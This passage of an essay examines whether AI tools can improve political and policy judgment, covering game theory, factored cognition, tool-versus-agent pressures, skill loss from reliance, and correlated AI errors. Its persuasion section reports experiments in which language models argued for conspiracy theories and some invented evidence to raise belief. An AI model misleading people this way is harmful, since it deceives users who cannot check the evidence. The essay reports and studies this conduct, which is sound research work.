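Two games show when information can change a choice. In a funding game, each of ten states decides whether to pay 4 units towards a shared project, such as early warning of pandemics. Each payment gives every state 1 unit. If all ten pay, each receives 10, for a net gain of 6. But a state gets back only 1 unit from its own payment, so each does better by not paying, and all end up with nothing.

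Suppose an AI tool could predict exactly how many other states will pay. If it predicts that all nine will, a state gets 9 by abstaining and 6 by paying. If it predicts that none will, the state gets 0 by abstaining and loses 3 by paying. Paying always leaves the state 3 worse off, so no forecast of what the others will do can change its decision. New information about the project itself could, but only if the project turned out to return more than 4 to the state for each payment it makes.

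The other game is about trust. Two states are developing a dangerous technology, and each can race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. A state that holds back alone gets 0, and a state that races gets 3 whatever the other does. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, which beats 3 only when *p* is above 75%. When *p* is 60%, holding back is worth 2.4, so the state races. If a verification tool raises *p* to 90%, holding back is worth 3.6 and becomes the better choice.

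In this game, two states that both want restraint can race only because each doubts the other, which is the kind of mistake optimists hope to prevent. Fearon thought that two states could easily solve this problem by talking. But political opponents do seem to get stuck in a similar one. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes research on a "subversion dilemma", in which citizens who value democracy abandon its rules because they expect the other party to do so first. Correcting citizens' exaggerated fears about their opponents increased their support for democratic norms.

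### When information helps and when it hurts

An honest verification tool can't always raise trust. Suppose a state starts with 60% trust that its rival will hold back, and the tool clears 90% of rivals that hold back and 15% of those that race. The tool gives a clean report 60% of the time, which raises trust to 90%, and a bad report 40% of the time, which lowers it to 15%. The state holds back after a clean report and races after a bad one, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.36. Without the tool, it would race and get 3.

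The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally for someone deciding alone. Free information never lowers a rational person's expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In symbols, if *a* is an action, *u* its utility and *s* the new information:

E[maxₐ E(u | a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E(u | a)

The left side is the expected result of learning *s* before choosing the best action, and the right side is the expected result of choosing without learning *s*. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who learns *s* can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

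Good's theorem doesn't cover cases where other people learn the same thing and react to it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off in such cases. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and both know that a flood will destroy one of the two crops, with equal chances. They can agree to share whatever survives, which guarantees each 50. If each farmer's utility is the square root of income, the agreement gives each a utility of about 7.1.

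Now suppose that before they sign, an accurate public forecast reveals which farm will lose its crop. The farmer whose crop is safe will refuse to share. Before the forecast arrives, each farmer therefore has an even chance of 100 or nothing, and an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The forecast is free and correct, yet both farmers would be right to pay to prevent it. It would help only if it came early enough to save some of the crop. If it came after they signed, it would make no difference, because each would still receive 50.

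Countries developing advanced AI may be in a similar position. As long as nobody knows who will win, an agreement to share the benefits protects everyone against losing. A tool that predicted the winner could destroy support for the agreement, so it would matter a great deal whether governments signed before using it.

### Tools that change the incentives

Optimists can accept all this and reply that tools may change the incentives. Forethought's reliability tracker, for example, is meant to give public figures more to lose by lying. The same approach can work in the funding game if the states play it every year and a tool easily records who has paid. Each state can then promise to keep paying only while all the others do. A state that cheats gets 9 instead of 6 that year and nothing afterwards, so it loses by cheating if it values next year's gains at more than a third of this year's. A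 shared record could therefore sustain cooperation in a game where forecasting the others' behaviour was useless.

Repetition helps only if the victim of cheating can still respond. Fearon compares states under threat of a surprise attack to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Records don't deter the first shot if the victim can't respond to it. A race to build superintelligent AI might have the same problem if the winner gained a permanent lead.

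AI tools might help more when the problem is private information. In principle, two rivals could let a bounded AI system examine their military secrets, release one estimate of who would win, and then erase everything it saw. Japan in 1904 could perhaps have proved its strength this way without revealing its plans. Both sides would have to trust the system. A state that benefits from a false reputation for strength would want to refuse, though refusing would make its rival suspicious.

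Commitment problems are harder to solve, because detecting a broken promise doesn't help a state that can't respond. In the example of the rising state, B could watch A break its promise next year and still have to accept $10. But Fearon notes that a rising state may be willing to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Verification would help in that case, because B needs to know that A has limited its power, for instance by capping the computers it uses to train AI. The limit also has to be hard to reverse, which monitoring can't guarantee.

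The tools would help with some of voters' failures but not others. Ignorant voters can still deter corruption if somebody else catches the culprits, so a few journalists with good AI tools could do much of the monitoring on everyone's behalf. Rational irrationality is much harder to correct, because nobody checks what a voter believes in the polling booth, and the voter has no reason to check either. A promise tracker, for example, would give a perfect score to a politician who promised the ruinous tariffs in Caplan's example and then imposed them.

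## The case that wise judgment cannot be split into tasks for tools

Even a government with every reason to decide well might not decide wisely by combining the answers of many good tools. Each tool does a defined task, so someone has to define the tasks and put the results together. Some sceptics think those two jobs require most of the wisdom.

Drexler's account of AI services is the main argument against this view. In it, no single service needs to be general, because some services would build new ones as the need arose. Many institutions already divide their thinking in a similar way. A drug regulator, for example, has toxicologists and statisticians who each answer their own questions, and it seems to make better decisions because it has both.

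### An experiment with film reviews

"Factored cognition" is the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small piece of the problem. Small pieces should be easier to check and automate. Ought (2020), a non-profit that worked on AI and reasoning, tested the idea with human judges. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with a small tree of sub-claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the tree and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

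The experiment covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full trees and the most favourable scoring rule, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. Overall, it was right 69% of the time. Ought picked that rule after seeing the results, and another reasonable rule gave an accuracy of only 55%.

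Under one scoring rule, nine false claims passed, and for eight of them, the judges had missed that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and no quotation could show judges that evidence for the claimed reason was missing. Some true claims failed because their evidence was spread too thinly. A whole paragraph can make it obvious that a reviewer likes a film even when no single sentence does.

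Some of these failures come from the rules of the experiment. A critic who could write "nothing here says what the reviewer was glad about" would probably have caught the China error, and Ought proposed allowing such comments. Still, a sceptic would have predicted both kinds of mistake, since someone who sees only one of two pieces can easily miss a gap between them.

### Stating the problem

Aristotle gave an early version of the sceptical argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which finds the means to any goal, good or bad. Practical wisdom deals with particular situations, which people learn about from experience, so a young person can be excellent at geometry without being practically wise. Part of the skill is seeing which features of a situation matter. If Aristotle is right, a committee does much of the difficult work, well or badly,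 when it chooses which questions to send to its tools.

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber made a related point about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called a problem "tame" if people can state it fully before they start to solve it, as with an equation or a chess puzzle, and "wicked" if they can't. If poverty is a lack of income, the obvious remedy is money. If it is a lack of skills, the remedy is training, and if it comes from a weak regional economy, the remedy is investment. Planners who have settled on a description have therefore mostly chosen a solution. They also can't easily experiment, because a city can't build a motorway as a trial and then undo it.

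Rudolf Laine, who offers a different reason for doubt, won the largest prize in the essay competition on automating wisdom for arguing that much of wisdom is stored experience, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. People can solve a problem by searching through the options or by applying what they and others learned from past cases. Stored experience often gives an answer without any steps that someone could check or hand to a tool. But this only partly counts against tools, because a language model is itself a huge store of past experience.

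David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, objected that following inherited practice is sometimes wise and sometimes superstitious. In his view, deliberate reasoning about whether the old lesson still applies is what makes it wise. Laine also accepts that stored experience is less useful when the world changes quickly, which makes it a weaker guide to new technologies.

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis defines philosophy as the search for assumptions that let people study one part of the world separately from the rest. Once chemists had the concepts of molecules and reactions, for example, they could work without settling what matter ultimately is. Ruthenis argues that nobody has found a similar way to divide philosophy itself, so nobody knows which sub-projects to hand out or how to tell whether one has succeeded. Developers also can't look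 up a single definition of wisdom, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom* describes four general approaches, which treat it as humility, accuracy, knowledge, or knowledge together with action.

Another judge of the competition, Bradford Saad, thought that Ruthenis had described only a narrow part of philosophy. Ruthenis's argument also relied partly on the weaknesses of the language models of the time. Even with better models, it would still be hard to know which tasks to hand out, unless a model itself found the right way to divide the work.

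### Should a country release gene-drive mosquitoes?

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a drive that would wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes. It splits the question into five parts and gives each to an excellent tool. The tools' answers below are invented.

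| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Does the drive work in caged mosquitoes? | Yes, it wipes out the whole cage within a year |
| Forecasts | How many deaths would a release prevent? | A 60% chance of 5,000 a year, otherwise none |
| Affected parties | Who would gain or lose? | Mainly children in malarial areas, and neighbouring countries the mosquitoes would reach |
| Value conflicts | What do these people disagree about? | Saving lives soon, or avoiding a permanent change that the neighbours haven't agreed to |
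| Framing | How else could the government put the question? | "How should we spend the malaria budget?" or "Who may decide for the region?" |

The government still has to choose among three ways to frame the decision, and every answer in the table is correct under all of them. If the question is whether to permit the drive, the alternative is doing nothing, and saving an expected 3,000 lives a year (0.6 × 5,000) is a strong reason to say yes. If the question is how to spend the malaria budget, the alternative might be vaccines and bed nets that would save 3,500 lives for the same money, in which case the drive should wait. If the question is who may decide, the government can't answer it alone.

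It also has to weigh the parts. Suppose officials score each option out of ten. Releasing the drive gets 8 for saving lives and 2 for keeping options open, while waiting five years gets 3 and 9. If saving lives has weight *w* and keeping options open has weight 1 − *w*, release wins when

8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

which means *w* must be above 7/12, or about 58%. A tool can find that threshold, and knowing it would help the officials see what they disagree about. The facts about mosquitoes don't tell them what *w* should be. An official who thinks the neighbours have a right to refuse would reject the whole formula, because it lets enough saved lives outweigh that right.

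Finally, the table leaves out immunity. People who survive repeated malaria infections build up partial immunity, which fades when they are no longer exposed. If the drive worked for ten years and the mosquitoes then became resistant to it, malaria would return to a population with much less protection. Leaving this out was much the same mistake that Ought's judges made. Nobody asked about immunity because the factual question was about mosquitoes and the forecast counted only the deaths a release would prevent.

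### Whether tools can help with the rest

The government could ask a language model what the table leaves out. A good model's answer would probably include immunity, since malaria researchers know about it. The government could also ask for twenty more ways to frame the problem and the best case for each. These are all bounded tasks, so tools can help with the remainder too.

A model might list a hundred possible omissions, but someone has to decide which ones deserve another month of study. If another tool ranks them, someone still has to judge the ranking. Rittel and Webber observed that wicked problems have no natural stopping point, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. A committee with no AI also has to stop and choose, so this argument doesn't show that using the tools would make its choice worse.

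The case for leaving the weighing to people is partly about authority. If even a clever tool set *w*, the decision might no longer reflect what the country's people care about. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* adds a safety argument. It treats wisdom as good intuition, which is easy to state and hard to justify, and warns against trusting an AI's intuitions when nobody can check them. It recommends building AI systems that reason in steps people can follow and leaving the final moral judgment to people, as MacAskill also suggested.

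This division of labour is sensible, but officials who only read finished answers may not get the experience of particular cases they need to weigh those answers well, as Aristotle might have pointed out. Working through some of the cases themselves would probably help.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Restricting AI to tools has a drawback if agents would give better advice. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools on both usefulness and intelligence. The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If human approval takes up half the time of a process, making everything else instant only doubles its speed. People also become a source of error as machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 wins increasingly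 came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes.

Gwern argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to look at, how long to think and what experiment to run will usually learn more than one that works with whatever it receives. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can, and it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has had enough training to know when acting is useless.

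Other pressures also push tools toward becoming agents. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal. The AI may be its owner's most capable resource, so the best plan may be to let the AI pursue the goal itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies want this because their customers do.

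The best reply is that advice needs less autonomy than action. Several of Gwern's examples are tasks that the user wants done, such as trading shares or driving a car, and having a person approve each step slows them down. In the mosquito decision, by contrast, if the analysis takes 30 days and the public debate takes 150, instant analysis shortens the process only from 180 days to 150. Removing the people would save far more time, but it would also remove the debate, which is much of what the government wanted.

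The argument about intelligence does apply to advice, but many of the "actions" on Gwern's list are harmless. Deciding how long to think or which document to read next doesn't require a lasting goal or power over the outside world. The proof also doesn't establish how large the advantage is, so an agent that is never worse than a tool might be only slightly better.

### Are forecasting systems tools?

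Today's leading forecasting systems are a good test of the boundary between tools and agents, because they do much more than answer from memory. In July 2026 the top system on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts, was Cassi AI's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system writes sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves and filters recent material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. Torchcast, a rival company, describes its design as "multi-agent".

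*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents a system with more freedom. At each step, a model writes down its current probability and the evidence on both sides, then decides whether to search, look up data or submit a forecast. It gets at most ten steps, and Murphy averages five separate runs.

One question was whether the WorldAtlas website would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model's estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search. The estimate rose to 65% when the model found the president's order to rename the gulf, then ended at 28% after the model concluded that the site used fixed map images that somebody would have to edit by hand. The other runs missed this, so the average estimate was 57%. The site didn't make the change in time.

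Murphy's system acts, observes the result and acts again, so it isn't a bounded tool if the definition rules out all such loops. But the danger in these loops is that a system could steer the world towards a goal, and this one only reads. It seems more sensible to allow a loop if it has a fixed limit on steps, can only read, carries nothing over from one question to the next, and earns no reward for how people react to its forecasts. A system that met those conditions would still be a tool, though close to being an agent. Combining several forecasts into one, as Cassi does with different models and Murphy does with repeated runs of the same model, adds no agency.

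The reading condition is the easiest to break by accident. A system with an ordinary web browser can submit forms and post messages as well as search, so developers have to block those actions rather than rely on the system having no reason to take them.

### How much agency adds to advice

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It scored one system on ForecastBench questions with different kinds of search, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The system scored 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 with a fixed procedure in which the model wrote three queries and read the results, and 0.1140 when the model could direct its own search and ask follow-up questions. With another search provider, the fixed procedure scored 0.1217 and self-directed search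 0.1182. Self-directed search therefore improved the score over the fixed procedure by about 0.0034, or roughly 3%, with either provider.

Giving models more freedom, such as access to search, doesn't always improve their forecasts. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) collected 15,000 forecasts from ten models on 150 prediction markets, with and without search. Search improved every model's overall score but made seven of the ten worse on politics. Without search, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market's accuracy on political questions, but with search its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's. The political results come from only 30 markets, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error.

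Planning before searching may help more than extra searching. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a system that built a model of the question before searching scored better than one that searched first (0.0802 versus 0.0882) and needed only half as many searches. The test covered just 37 events. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) treats choosing between searching, reasoning and deferring to an outside estimate as a skill that can be measured separately.

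Murphy reproduces an April 2026 leaderboard on which the best multi-stage system scored 67.9 out of 100 and a single model that answered once, with no search or tools, scored 67.8. These scores make agency look even less important, but the single model was given the crowd's forecast, so people had already done much of the searching for it. The two systems also answered different sets of questions.

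All of these tests measure forecasts, which are only one row of the mosquito table. To find out how much agency adds to advice as a whole, researchers could give the same model the same policy questions and the same computing budget in four versions:

1. It answers once from a fixed file of documents.
2. It follows a fixed search procedure.
3. It directs its own reading, with a limit on steps and no power to do anything but read.
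4. It works as an agent for several weeks and can email experts or commission surveys.

Officials would then make decisions using the briefings, without knowing which version produced them. The researchers would score the forecasts. They would also leave something important out of some questions, frame others misleadingly, and count how often each version pointed out these problems. The equal budget matters because an agent usually does more computation, and a fixed procedure might do as well if it ran five times. The difference in performance between the self-directed reader and the free agent would measure how much is lost by restricting AI to tools.

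Forecast scores alone might not reveal that difference. If it were as small as 0.0034, and the gap between two versions on a single question had a standard deviation of 0.1, the researchers would need nearly 7,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Counting the hidden omissions and misleading frames each version catches would probably be more informative, because one version might catch most of them while another caught hardly any.

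## The case that AI assistance weakens the reasoning it supports

An accurate and complete AI-written briefing can still leave the officials who read it less able to judge the next one. Some critics of AI tools expect this to happen often, because people learn to reason by doing it. Others worry that if everyone consults a few similar AI systems, a society will have fewer independent opinions and will believe whatever those systems argue for.

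### Deliberation as practice

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear others' reasons and may change their minds before a decision. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), who work on citizens' assemblies, argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that this discussion also trains citizens. In these assemblies, people chosen by lot study a public question and make recommendations. If only the decision mattered, it would make sense to automate as much of the discussion as possible, but members also practise weighing evidence, listening, putting up with conflict and reaching a shared judgment, and these abilities weaken without use.

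Chwalisz and colleagues judge a tool by what people can do once it is gone, a test they take from David Krakauer. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus can still do it without one. By this standard, automatic transcription does an assembly almost no harm. When a machine writes the first draft of a summary, members lose some practice, which may be worth it if they then argue over the draft and revise it. If a language model decides what the group thinks, members don't do that reasoning at all. Researchers have tested few of these tools this way, so Chwalisz and colleagues mostly have to infer the results.

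Other theorists object to the goal of agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticises the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements people with opposing views can accept, for giving its users a secondary role, since they write and rate opinions in private. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that when values really conflict, democracy lets the losing side keep its standing and challenge the decision later. Suppose a town is debating a road that would destroy 20 homes. Nearly everyone might accept the statement "we need better transport and fair treatment for those affected", but it hides the question of whether to knock the homes down.

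Pressly observes in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* that scholars have paid relatively little attention to how AI affects civic education and the experience of being a citizen. That experience includes whether people want to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked a representative sample of 1,850 Germans to read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, such as summarising arguments or translating. For each person, three of the tasks were randomly assigned to AI and the other three to humans.

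People were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, by 0.30 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.98 (d of about 0.15). They also expected worse deliberation (d of about 0.22). Both effects were small but uneven. People who thought well of AI showed little or no reluctance, so an assembly that advertised its use of AI might attract too many of them. Respondents particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use. However, they had only read descriptions and might have felt differently after trying the tools.

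Supporters reply that AI could bring deliberation to people who now get none. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* argues that AI mediation could widen participation and make it more equal, and Enríquez and colleagues want AI to lower the barriers to taking part while people keep making the choices. Organisers have held a little over 1,000 assemblies and similar events worldwide, which at 100 members each would have trained only about 100,000 people, so a tool that gave far more people slightly worse practice could still leave a society better at deliberating. The Knight Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that the debate pays too much attention to deliberation and selection by lot, and too little to the lasting groups through which citizens act together.

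### Do people lose the skill?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiments on reliance. In the first experiment, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others did the same problems alone. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more problems.

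However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the AI could help weak participants solve enough to stay in. They fixed this by testing everyone beforehand in a second experiment with 585 people. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%, d = 0.20). In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse alone after using the AI.

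What people ask an AI for seems to affect how well they later solve problems without it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the first test. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have done worse later because they cared less.

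These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and nobody earned more for a correct answer. Missing 12 practice problems is also different from losing a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments like these don't establish lasting skill loss, and cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it, with no detectable decline afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. That gap could partly reflect existing differences between the people who chose to ask and those who didn't. The experiment does show that people's scores with AI overstate what they can do without it.

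*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. The AI raised accuracy by 21% while people were using it, but by week 4 their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. This is limited evidence of harm, because the study had no comparison group without AI and each test had only a few items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the AI helped, also didn't change significantly, though it should have fallen if people were losing the skill.

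*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI cut both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they kept. Few people now think calculators ruined mathematics, and the paper explains the difference by noting that a calculator leaves the student to work out which sum to do, whereas a language model can take over the whole problem. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

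*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people could consult an AI on a reasoning test. Accurate advice raised scores, and faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people with no AI. Consulting the AI made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. That could do more harm on a committee than in a classroom, since an official who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

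### Tools that ask questions

Defenders of AI tools reply that these are faults of tools that hand over answers. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, also covered in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, high-school students with unrestricted AI did better during maths practice but worse afterwards than students who had practised without it. A version that guided students step by step largely removed the harm. So the tool's design mattered a great deal, though avoiding harm is a lower standard than improving on ordinary practice.

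*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) reports a study of 270 pupils, in three equal groups, who learned about how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the question with an AI that asked for evidence and raised missing viewpoints but would not make the decision. Another used printed questions instead, and the third had ordinary lessons. All three improved at reasoning through the decision, and the AI group improved most. But the study assigned whole classes to each method, so a few good teachers could account for some of the difference. It also appeared in a minor journal, and its result deserves little weight until someone replicates it.

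*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026), a more careful test with adults, found both benefits and drawbacks. The 402 participants predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Some saw an AI's recommendation. Others gave their own prediction and reasons, and the AI then questioned them without ever showing its own prediction. For example, it asked how much their confidence would change if they also considered the kitchen.

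People questioned by the AI ended up agreeing with its wrong predictions 54% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw recommendations. But they also rejected its correct predictions more often, 28% of the time compared with 20%. They were no more accurate overall, learned nothing measurable about house prices and found the work harder. Of the 102 people who gave a valid answer when asked which kind of help they preferred, 75 chose the plain recommendation.

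Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is. Questioning prevented about 13 errors for every 100 wrong predictions and caused about 8 for every 100 right ones. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and people who reject a wrong prediction always find the right answer, questioning helps when

13(1 − *a*) > 8*a*

which means *a* must be below about 62%. The AI in the experiment was right 80% of the time. For a moral question, or a forecast about an unprecedented war, nobody may know what *a* is, and that makes questioning look like a better bet.

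Some assemblies in Japan already use tools of this kind. After hearing an expert, members answer questions from an app called Cartographer about what they think and what they don't yet understand. They then go through the answers together before the discussion begins. This at least avoids the objection that people prefer recommendations, because the organisers choose the tool.

### A hundred advisers who make the same mistakes

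Averaging many people's estimates usually improves accuracy because some people guess too high and others too low. If they all consult the same AI, more of them will err in the same direction, and averaging will cancel out less of the error.

Suppose there are *n* equally accurate advisers with no overall bias. Each has an error variance of σ², which is the average squared size of their errors, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of *r*. The error variance of their average estimate is then

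σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* independent advisers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If 100 advisers have errors that correlate at *r* = 0.3, they are equivalent to *m* = 100 / 30.7, or about 3, independent advisers. Adding thousands more would hardly help, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 here.

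An AI tool can make a group's average judgment less accurate even while making every member more accurate. Suppose 100 people working alone each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1. Their average has an error variance of about 0.11. If an AI tool halves each person's error variance but raises the correlation to 0.3, the average's error variance rises to about 0.15. At that correlation, the tool would have to cut individual error variance by nearly two-thirds to leave the group as accurate as before.

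*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd. At that correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

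Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will make identical errors on every toss, because the error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome. But all three models also shared a bias, overestimating the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These models are old, and current ones may have different faults.

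Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts. But it was also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro accounted for that, no clear AI influence remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus users are also far from typical. Their combined forecasts were more accurate than the best model's (Brier scores of 0.084 and 0.161), so they had little reason to copy it.

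The models may have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT, the crowd already tended to be wrong on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, although Spiro could compare only five topics. If the models did learn these biases from people, someone who asks an AI to check a popular mistake may get the same mistake back.

Groups can keep their members' judgments independent by having them write down their own estimates before they see the AI's. Tools that ask questions should also help, since each person still has to come up with an answer. But if an AI is much more accurate than the people consulting it, the group may do better to give up some independence and accept the errors that come from relying on the AI.

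### Persuasion in both directions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the effect of using AI to mislead people. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered average belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. Participants thought the AI was about equally unbiased whichever side it argued, and they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger.

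The AI easily repaired the damage by correcting its false claims in a second conversation, which lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Outside an experiment, a misleading AI is unlikely to follow up with a correction. Telling the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also limited the damage. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11.0. It did some of the remaining damage with true facts picked to give a false impression.

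Another set of experiments suggests that people respond to the evidence more than to the AI presenting it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments with 2,193 people, most of whom talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI persuaded people about as well when they were warned that it would try to change their minds, and when a single message replaced the conversation. Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. This is reassuring about people's independence, since good reasoners change their minds in response to evidence. But people can't easily check evidence during a conversation, so the same habit can let an AI mislead them with made-up evidence.

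Newer models differ widely in how readily they promote conspiracy theories. In the last of the experiments, researchers allowed four models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, which lowered belief by 14 points. People were more careful about what they would say in public. After an AI argued against a theory, the share willing to post against it rose by 22 percentage points, while arguing for a theory raised the share willing to promote it by at most 9 points.

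A tool that only asked questions could also be misused in this way. It could ask about every suspicious detail of an event and never about the ordinary explanations, and the user would feel that they had worked out the conspiracy for themselves.

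## Does laying out arguments in a structured form improve judgment?

Setting out the whole argument gives some protection against slanted questions, because people can see what the argument leaves out. An argument map does this with a diagram showing which claims support or oppose others. Some university teachers have used mapping software since around 2000. Intelligence agencies have structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to reduce bias in weighing evidence. Trials of both give some idea of what an AI tool could achieve by organising people's reasoning.

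### Mapping a policy argument

Twardy, in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, gives the example of an editorial in favour of opening safe injecting rooms for heroin users in Australia, because such rooms reduce deaths. In a map of the argument, each claim rests on the claims indented beneath it:

- Australia should open safe injecting rooms for heroin users.
  - The rooms will cut deaths among heroin users in Australia.
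    - Similar rooms cut these deaths in other countries.
    - [Australia is like those countries in the ways that matter.]
  - [The rooms will have no other serious social costs.]
  - [Australia should cut these deaths if it can do so without such costs.]

The brackets mark hidden premises, which the writer relied on but did not state. Students find them with the "Rabbit Rule", which requires every important term in a conclusion to appear somewhere in the reason for it. A conclusion about rabbits, for example, needs a premise that mentions rabbits. Here the conclusion contains "should", but the editorial's only stated reason is that the rooms will save lives, so a claim about what Australia ought to do must be missing.

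Two people who disagree about the rooms can use the map to work out whether they disagree about the facts or about that moral premise. The map also shows that the three claims directly under the conclusion form a single reason, because each supports the conclusion only if the others are true. A reader who is 80% sure of each claim, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 51% sure that all three are true (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Students often draw such claims as separate reasons, which makes it look as if the argument could still work if one of them were false.

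The Rabbit Rule checks an argument's words rather than its meaning, so it can miss a gap in the reasoning. The claim about the film banned in China, which fooled Ought's judges, might well have passed, because the evidence mentioned all the right subjects without connecting them.

### Gains in the classroom

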